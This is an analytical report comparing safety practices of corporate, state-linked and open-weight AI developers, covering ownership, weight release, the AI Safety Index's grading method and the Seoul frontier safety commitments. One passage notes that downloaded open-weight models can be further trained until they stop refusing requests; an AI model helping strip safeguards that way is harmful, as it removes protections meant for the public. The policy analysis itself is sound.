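# Comparing safety practices across corporate, state-linked and open-weight AI developers

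## Developers, their owners and how they release models

AI developers are the companies, laboratories and research institutes that train and release large AI models. Investors own most of them, governments own several, and a few are nonprofits. Some keep their models on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. The most capable models may help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and they sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, so outside groups have begun to compare what developers do about safety. The best known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades nine companies. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, studies Chinese developers. Other researchers have followed the companies that signed safety commitments at an AI summit in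 Seoul in 2024.

"Corporate" and "state-linked" describe who owns a developer, whereas "open-weight" describes how it releases its models. A single firm can be all three, so treating them as separate groups and asking which is the most careful can mislead.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, is a corporate developer that has state investors and publishes its models. It grew out of Tsinghua University and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, raising about HK$4.35 billion according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal. Shanghai's state-backed investors had put in 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) in July 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) lists earlier backers, including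 a Beijing AI industry fund and local government funds from Chengdu, Hangzhou and Zhuhai. In June 2026, Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.2, its most powerful model at the time, under the permissive MIT licence, according to Chang, in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*.

Before Zhipu's listing, no single shareholder controlled the company, but the founder, the chairman and entities allied with them held almost 37% of the votes, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026) shows that one fund bearing the name of China's social security fund held 6.7 million of the company's 445.8 million shares, about 1.5%, at the time of the shareholders' meeting. The announcement names only the shareholders who had to abstain from one vote, so the state's total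 stake may well be larger.

Z.ai is state-backed, meaning that a government or its funds hold a stake in the company but do not run it as a public body. A state-run developer, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, is one that a government founds, funds and directs. "State-linked" covers both. Being regulated by a state does not make a developer state-linked, or every developer would qualify. Having a state as a customer does not either. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, but a defence contract gives a ministry influence without ownership.

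Taken literally, the definition also covers developers outside China. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, so France's leading developer is corporate, state-backed and open-weight. State funds from the Gulf have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A small holding presumably gives a foreign fund little say over how a company tests its models, so it would be odd to treat it like a city government's stake in a local developer.

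### Fifteen developers in late 2026

| Developer | Country | Owner | Legal form | State ties | Release of current flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Investors (including Amazon and Google), founders, staff | Public benefit corporation | Minority stakes of foreign state funds | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors, staff | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Minority stake of an Abu Dhabi fund; US defence work | Closed |
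| Google DeepMind | UK and US | Alphabet | Subsidiary of a listed company | US defence work | Closed |
| Meta | US | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Listed company | US defence work | Closed at launch (Muse Spark, April 2026); earlier Llama flagships open-weight |
| xAI | US | SpaceX | Subsidiary | Gulf funds among its early investors; US defence work | Closed |
| Amazon | US | Public shareholders | Listed company | US government cloud contracts | Both closed and open-weight models |
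| Mistral | France | Founders and investors | Private company | State-backed (Bpifrance) | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Public shareholders | Listed company; a cloud subsidiary develops the models | US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba denies | Closed (Qwen4-Max) |
| DeepSeek | China | Hedge fund High-Flyer (as of December 2025) | Private company | Little or no direct state support (as of December 2025) | Open-weight |
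| Z.ai | China | Public shareholders, founders, state and private funds | Listed joint stock company | State-backed (several city funds) | Staged: service first, weights promised (GLM-5.4) |
| Moonshot | China | Founders and investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Private company (as of December 2025) | No major state investor known | Open-weight |
| G42 | UAE | Abu Dhabi investors, including the state fund Mubadala; Microsoft | Private company | State-backed; the UAE's national security adviser chairs it | Open-weight |
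| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Public research institute | State-run | Open-weight (Falcon) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Government | Public research institute | State-run | Open-weight (Intern models) |
| Allen Institute for AI | US | None; a board governs it | Nonprofit | Federal research grants | Open-weight (Olmo) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. They therefore do not belong with the nonprofits. The term "nonprofit" can also obscure a developer's links to the state. For example, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) groups the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with nonprofit and university laboratories, although government support helped to create it.

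How a developer releases its models is less stable than who owns it. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" line that outsiders could download, according to a Korean developers' forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November with closed weights. Alibaba plans to publish only smaller models of the new generation. Baidu, another large Chinese company, had moved the other way in June 2025, when it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly after its chief executive had praised closed models for years. Neither company changed owners. Release mode is best treated as a property of a particular model at a particular date, because a ranking that lists Alibaba as "open-weight" can go out of date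 within three months.

A developer's country also correlates strongly with how it releases models. In the December 2025 ranking of open-weight models that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, 23 of the top 25 were Chinese, one was French (Mistral's) and one was American (OpenAI's). Comparing open-weight developers with closed ones therefore largely means comparing Chinese developers with American ones. Government policy may account for part of this, even without state ownership. The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since at least its 2017 development plan, though mostly by creating favourable conditions and seldom through direct subsidy. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support when it made Chinese open models famous.

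### Weights, and why publishing them cannot be undone

A language model turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs. After training, the weights encode nearly everything the model can do, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests that the developer has trained into it.

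The weights are files. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 2.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model that large takes a cluster of expensive chips, which limits who can use it. Models with around a billion parameters can run on a phone.

With a closed model, the files stay with the developer or its partners. Users send requests over the internet, so the developer can filter requests, ban a customer, fix a fault quickly or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access to two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chang reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards. No comparable order could recall GLM-5.2 once its weights were released.

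Each download of an open-weight model creates a complete copy on a machine that the developer does not control. A hosting site can delete only its own copy, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central data source shows where open models end up. People also modify their copies and upload the results as new models. In September 2025, Chinese models were the basis of 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a researcher later finds a dangerous ability or a serious flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who wants the model without its safeguards can also train it further on a small set of examples until it stops refusing requests. A company that offers such training as a service can screen customers and their data, but the owner of a downloaded copy can train it without that screening.

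Licences do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. Its licence requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a security review if they want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A cloud company with lawyers will probably comply, but an anonymous hacker has no reason to follow a licence.

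Publishing a model's weights lets users keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs, often cheaply, and lets independent researchers inspect it directly. Models described as "open" differ in how much their developers release. Many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public, which few developers offer. For safety, though, publishing the weights is the most important step, because mistakes made before it are permanent.

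### Three outcomes to observe

"Safety practice" is too loose a term to compare across developers. It is easier to compare three outcomes, each of which an outsider could in principle check against a dated record.

Pre-deployment testing is safety testing that the developer or outsiders finish before a model's release. An observer needs to know who the testers were, what they looked for, which version of the model they examined, and whether they finished before the first outside users got access. Among other things, the Future of Life Institute looks for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks, and human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments measuring how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. It also asks whether unaffiliated experts had meaningful access before the public did.

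On 23 November 2026, Z.ai opened its new flagship model, GLM-5.4, to all subscribers of its coding service. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that the programming interface, through which other companies build a model into their products, was to follow once a safety assessment was complete, and that the weights would be released later in a "responsible" way. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) records that the interface opened on 2 December. The assessment was presumably finished by then, but at least part of it was still incomplete when subscribers began using the model. It seems right to count a model as released when the first outside customers have access. Publishing the weights then needs a separate check, because tests that were adequate for a service the company can switch off may not be adequate for files it cannot recall.

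Safety disclosure is what a developer publishes about risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. It does not include weights and code, so a developer can release a model's weights and code in full while publishing almost nothing about its safety. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four Chinese model families from 2025, all with open weights, architecture and code. The technical reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 gave detailed benchmark results. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, published two and a half weeks after the model, had a section on safety evaluations. DeepSeek published a technical report on R1 two days after launch, but a 12-page safety report came only with a later, peer-reviewed version. An observer can record whether a document exists, when it appeared and which of risks, tests, safeguards and incidents it covers.

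Outsiders learn about most testing from what developers choose to publish, so a laboratory that tests carefully and publishes nothing looks the same to them as one that does not test. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. If state-run laboratories appeared to test less than companies do, researchers would first have to rule out that those laboratories only publish less.

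Release caution means delaying, restricting, altering or withholding a model because of its risks. To identify it, an observer needs both a change to the release and a stated reason that concerns risk. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 qualifies because the company added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing the weights, citing the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Qwen4-Max is a mixed case. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills, which counts as altering a model because of its risks. Keeping the weights closed does not count, because Alibaba's announcement gave no safety reason for it and a company can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. Anthropic's suspension of its models in June does not count either, since the government ordered it. Stated reasons are weak evidence, because a company that is late for commercial reasons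 has an incentive to describe the delay as caution.

### What three views predict

One view is that profit makes developers careless. Testing costs money, delays reduce sales, and shareholders notice both. Z.ai's shares closed 32.8% higher on the first day of trading after the launch of GLM-5.2, and a gain like that may make it harder for a board to postpone the next model. If so, developers without shareholders, including the Allen Institute for AI and state-run bodies such as TII and Shanghai AI Laboratory, should do better on all three outcomes. Public benefit corporations might fall somewhere in between.

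A second view is that developers cut corners because they fear a rival will beat them, and that a state laboratory or a nonprofit in the same race would feel the same fear. The Future of Life Institute offers some indirect support. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time. On this view, ownership should matter little and a developer's position in the race should matter more. It is unclear whether leading makes a developer more or less careful, because a leader may have time to spare for tests or may have the most to lose by pausing. The jump in Z.ai's shares also fits this view, since it coincided with the US order that took rival American models off the market overseas.

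The third view is that developers mostly do what the law makes them do. If so, country should matter most. A listed company and a state-run laboratory in China should resemble each other more than either resembles its American counterpart, and a new law should change the behaviour of every developer it covers at about the same time. The laws do differ. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on advanced AI, the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models, and China combines binding rules with technical standards and policy guidance. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies in its index largely to China's regulatory environment.

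The three causes could all operate at once, so the most useful comparisons hold something constant. Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek share a country and a release mode but have different owners. DeepSeek and Mistral are both private companies that publish weights, but they operate under different laws. Alibaba can be compared with itself before and after it closed its flagship. Other combinations are missing. None of the state-run developers in the table keeps its flagship closed, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit, does not compete at the frontier, i.e. among the most capable general-purpose models. This second gap makes it harder to tell whether profit is to blame. A nonprofit with a weaker model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for and less reason to delay a release, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave with a model as capable as OpenAI's.

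## How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The AI Safety Index covers nine of the fifteen developers in the table above. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence about each one, outside experts use it to assign letter grades in six domains, and the Institute averages the grades into an overall score. All nine developers are companies, including the state-backed Z.ai and Mistral. The Index includes no state-run laboratories or nonprofits, so it cannot show whether developers without shareholders behave differently from companies.

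The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the fourth edition, published in July 2026, by starting with the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. The Institute had made the same exception for Meta in December 2025. Mistral presumably qualified as the European company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the Institute evidently counts it with its American parent. The nine companies' models therefore differ a good deal in capability, which makes their testing records harder to compare.

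The Institute collects facts about each company under 37 headings, which it calls indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, human uplift trials, outside testing and review, rewards for people who find flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against further training, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
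| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures, limits and governs severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, internal monitoring, safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of models' instructions and intended behaviour, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, leaders' statements, lobbying |

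These domains match the three outcomes in the previous section only loosely. Pre-deployment testing falls mostly under Risk Assessment. Safety disclosure affects every domain, since most of the evidence is material that companies chose to publish. Release caution has no domain of its own, although pledges to pause development come up under Safety Frameworks. A company's overall grade is therefore a poor measure of any single outcome.

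The score also depends partly on ownership. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and in December 2025 the Institute reported that reviewers preferred OpenAI's new form, a public benefit corporation, to a purely for-profit one. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, legal structure would make up a twenty-fourth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on it would raise that score by about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Comparing overall scores across types of ownership will therefore show a small effect that comes from the grading itself.

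### From evidence to letters

For the 2026 edition, the Institute's staff read model documentation, research papers, company policies, testimony, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June. They preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but relied on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

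The staff then compiled grading sheets that set out the evidence on each company for each indicator. The entries vary widely in length. Anthropic's entry on tests for help with biological and chemical weapons summarises eleven pages of documentation, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral consist of the words "Not Mentioned". For each domain, the sheets also summarise the European Union's code of practice and the relevant American state laws and Chinese rules.

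Seven volunteer reviewers (six academics and the head of an advocacy group) received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F and, if they wished, a short justification. The Institute supplied a grading scale but no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer who cared more about whistleblowing than about legal structure could give it more weight. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

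| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
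| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale: B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, and so on down to D- at 0.7 and F at 0. Anthropic's six letters therefore give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55,

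which is lower than the published 2.66. Rounding explains the gap. In the December 2025 edition, the Institute printed the domain scores as numbers too, and Anthropic's were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. Their plain average is 2.67, exactly the overall score in that edition, so the domains count equally. The 2.65 appeared as a C+, although it lies closer to a B-. A letter evidently marks the highest threshold that a score has reached. Applied to the 2026 letters, this rule puts Anthropic's overall score somewhere between 2.55 and 2.90, and 2.66 fits.

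In the 2026 edition, the Institute lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table is right, because under the same rule a C+ starts at 2.3, and in December the Institute graded a domain score of exactly 2.28 as a C. The C+ in the text is probably a slip. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions because its score fell by 0.03.

An F covers every score below 0.7, so companies with an F can differ more in score than companies that share any other grade. xAI and Mistral both received an F, but xAI missed a D- by only 0.05 and scored about twice as high as Mistral.

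Because the index weights its domains equally, each of the four governance indicators also counts, on average, two and a half times as much as each of the ten information-sharing indicators. Low grades in Existential Safety also reduce every company's overall score. No company scored above a D+ in that domain, and six of the nine failed. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for keeping very advanced systems under control. According to the Institute, these three did better than the rest because they had a stronger record of publishing relevant research and supporting outside researchers.

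The grades apply to models that companies had released by the spring of 2026, such as Z.ai's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Both companies have since replaced their flagship models, and Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights came too late to affect its grade.

### Four editions since December 2024

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
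| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), graded six companies on 42 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C and Meta last with an F. Zhipu, the only Chinese company, finished ahead of xAI and Meta. In July 2025 the Institute added DeepSeek and reduced the indicators to 34. The main change at the top was that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, as Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. OpenAI's score had risen by 0.78 in seven months, an increase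 no company has matched since, while Zhipu's had dropped by almost half.

The December 2025 edition added Alibaba Cloud. The Institute kept 32 of the 34 indicators and added three about voluntary commitments. The two it dropped were one-off robustness tests by Britain's AI Safety Institute and Cisco that nobody could repeat on newer models. The Institute also gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation for the first time, to correct what it saw as a possible bias in earlier editions. Two new reviewers joined the panel, including the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

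Z.ai and DeepSeek both gained at least half a point in that edition. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled, although the Institute was still grading R1, a model from January 2025. The Institute did credit DeepSeek for some new conduct, as its employees had spoken more openly about severe risks and the company had helped write standards. But the evidence, the briefing and the panel all changed at once, and readers cannot separate their effects using the published scores. The higher scores are therefore not enough to conclude that Chinese companies became much safer in the second half of 2025.

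All three Chinese companies scored lower in July 2026, even though the Institute kept the briefing. The drop is not good evidence that they became more dangerous, because seven of the eight companies already in the Index scored lower than before, and only Meta improved. The Institute had added two indicators under Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. These additions are unlikely to explain the general decline, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that domain went up. Both companies' Risk Assessment grades fell from B to C+.

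The panel had changed again, with two reviewers leaving and one joining. If four people grade each domain and one is replaced by someone who marks one step lower throughout, every company's overall score drops by nearly 0.08, even if its practices stay the same. The three leaders lost between 0.01 and 0.07, so their scores are best read as flat. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, which is too much to result from one strict grader.

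### Companies that answer and companies that do not

In both December 2025 and 2026, the five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Meta began answering in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and other things changed at Meta and xAI. Meta published a long safety report on its Muse Spark model, while xAI faced reports that people were using its Grok model to produce sexual images, including images of minors. Still, survey answers give reviewers evidence they can credit. In 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described an internal one in the survey and received a D for governance. In 2026 it gave no answers and received an F. The survey probably accounts for some of the movement in the middle of the table,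 where 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December 2025.

Some important practices are not visible to the public. For instance, the Institute does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this security.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the Institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the survey. The other records whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the Institute had recruited signatories as varied as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Companies can earn credit for supporting their grader's campaign, and in December 2025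 reviewers credited Z.ai because its leadership had endorsed the statement.

The effect on the ranking is small. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, and raising both from F to A would add about 0.13 points. That is too little to change the order of the top four, but it is thirteen times the gap between Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba, which did not.

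The Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, so it makes sense to reward them for cooperating. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). But the indicators that reward cooperation don't help show which company tests its models best.

### How far the reviewers' judgement can be checked

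Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how closely the reviewers agreed or how many graded each domain. The reviewers' comments suggest that they sometimes disagreed. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Such differences can decide a close ranking. In December 2025 the Institute required at least three reviewers per domain. If exactly three graded a domain, one reviewer changing a D to a D+ would add 0.017 to a company's overall score, enough to put Alibaba above Z.ai.

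The lack of fixed weights makes some results hard to interpret. The Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their bans too. Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous to handle. One reviewer wrote that this withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The rise may have been tiny, since the earlier score was 2.65, and other reviewers may have liked the framework's new detail. Outsiders can't check either possibility because the individual grades are confidential.

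The Institute's defence is that reviewers hold every company to the same absolute standards, whatever its size or country, so one company's decline cannot lift another's grade. Absolute standards still require some agreement about what adequate safety looks like, and there may not be enough of it yet. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), John McDermid, a safety engineer who directs the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, wrote that the low grades in the first edition were unsurprising. Companies' frameworks emphasised testing finished models over designing them to be safe, and McDermid thought the underlying science of evaluation needed strengthening. If so, the gap between Anthropic's C+ and an A reflects the state of the field as much as Anthropic's own practices, and the differences between companies' grades are more informative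 than their distance from an A.

The Institute publishes the grading sheets and the survey answers, so a reader who distrusts the reviewers can ignore the letter grades, look up what each company did on a given indicator, and apply different weights. The sheets are more useful than the grades for this report's later questions about testing and disclosure.

Readers may have reason to doubt the reviewers' neutrality. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. Four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had also sat on the first panel. These worries don't make the reviewers wrong about which company tests more, since people who worry about a danger have often studied it. Neutrality matters more for indicators that involve politics, such as the one on companies' engagement with AI safety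 legislation, where reviewers marked OpenAI down partly for opposing a Californian bill. Opposing a bill would lower a company's safety grade even if its reasons were unrelated to how it treats its own models.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The briefing on Chinese regulation is meant to stop reviewers from judging Chinese companies by American practices. American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, whereas China's rules include many drafts that signal what the government will soon require. The Institute says it is not obvious whether a company is more likely to honour its own promises or a standard not yet in force. Fines under China's binding rules can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and few voluntary promises carry comparable penalties.

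The briefing helps Chinese companies most where the law sets a specific requirement. In December 2025, reviewers praised them for watermarking AI-generated content, which a national standard requires. The briefing helps much less with severe risks, because China has no binding national rule on how companies should assess them. Reviewers can also hold compliance against a company. They described Z.ai's deference to government guidance on existential risk as "complete passivity", and the Institute's recommendations for Alibaba and DeepSeek repeat the phrase. The grades therefore still favour companies that go beyond the law and disclose that they do. This standard is defensible, but it suits companies in countries where such disclosure is normal. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary schemes, including a reporting process run by the G7, of which China is not a member.

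Mistral, which came last, objects that the Index penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which no open-weight developer can do. In December 2025 the Institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. However, open release could earn credit as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers doubted that it should count.

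Most of Mistral's Fs have little to do with its open weights. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or the results of dangerous capability evaluations as easily as a closed one can, but Mistral had published no framework. xAI also failed, even though it keeps its flagship model closed. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, both cautioned against a simple explanation for the cluster of open-weight companies at the bottom. Tegmark declined to guess whether the three leaders do well because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have worked on safety the longest.

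## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have not published a safety framework, a policy on severe risks. Mistral and Z.ai signed an international promise to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed it. Eighteen other organisations have made the same promise, so anyone can compare the signatories' records without relying on a reviewer's grades.

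### What the signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 signatories, on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, highlighted the signatures of Z.ai and Abu Dhabi's state-run Technology Innovation Institute (TII). The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

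AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text. Each signatory first sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of models or situations that would cross them. It then assesses each model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do so, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

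Signatories also agreed to publish a framework setting all this out before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. They cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models available, so a company with weaker models can argue that little in the text applies to it. Signatories may change their approach over time, but they must announce the change and give their reasons. The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, which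 matters for the later dispute over pausing.

### Who has published a framework

Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined after the summit. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The most useful record of who kept the promise is *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. It lists 12 signatories that have published a framework, six that have not, and two that have published something narrower.

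| Signatory | Country | Ownership | Framework published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Listed company | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Public benefit corporation | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Subsidiary of a listed company | Yes |
| IBM | US | Listed company | Partly: a summary of existing AI governance |
| Inflection AI | US | Private company | No |
| Magic (joined later) | US | Private company | Yes |
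| Meta | US | Listed company | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Listed company | Yes |
| NVIDIA (joined later) | US | Listed company | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Yes |
| xAI | US | Subsidiary of SpaceX | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Private company | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Private company, state-backed | No |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed company | Yes |
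| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Listed company | Partly: a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| 01.AI (joined later) | China | Private company | No |
| MiniMax (joined later) | China | Listed company | No |
| Z.ai | China | Listed company, state-backed | No |
| G42 | UAE | Private company, state-backed | Yes |
| TII | UAE | State-run institute | No |

The Future of Life Institute checked seven of these signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral) again in June 2026, and none had changed category. For the others, the table gives METR's findings as of December 2025.

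Nine of the 11 American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Counting IBM and Samsung as publishers would make it ten of 11 and four of nine, so the gap remains under a looser reading of the commitment. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul. Without those three, the American figure is six of eight, still well above three of nine.

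The deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, so at least seven frameworks appeared in the year of the Paris summit. American laws that require frameworks came later, so they cannot explain why companies published them in time for the summit, though they may explain why companies have kept them since.

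Ownership seems to make little difference among the nine signatories outside the United States, where one of the four state-linked developers has published a framework, compared with two of the other five. The gap is wider across the whole table, at one of four state-linked signatories compared with 11 of the other 16. But all four are outside the United States, where publication is less common. The classification is also rough, because public pension funds and development banks hold shares in several other signatories, including Naver and Cohere.

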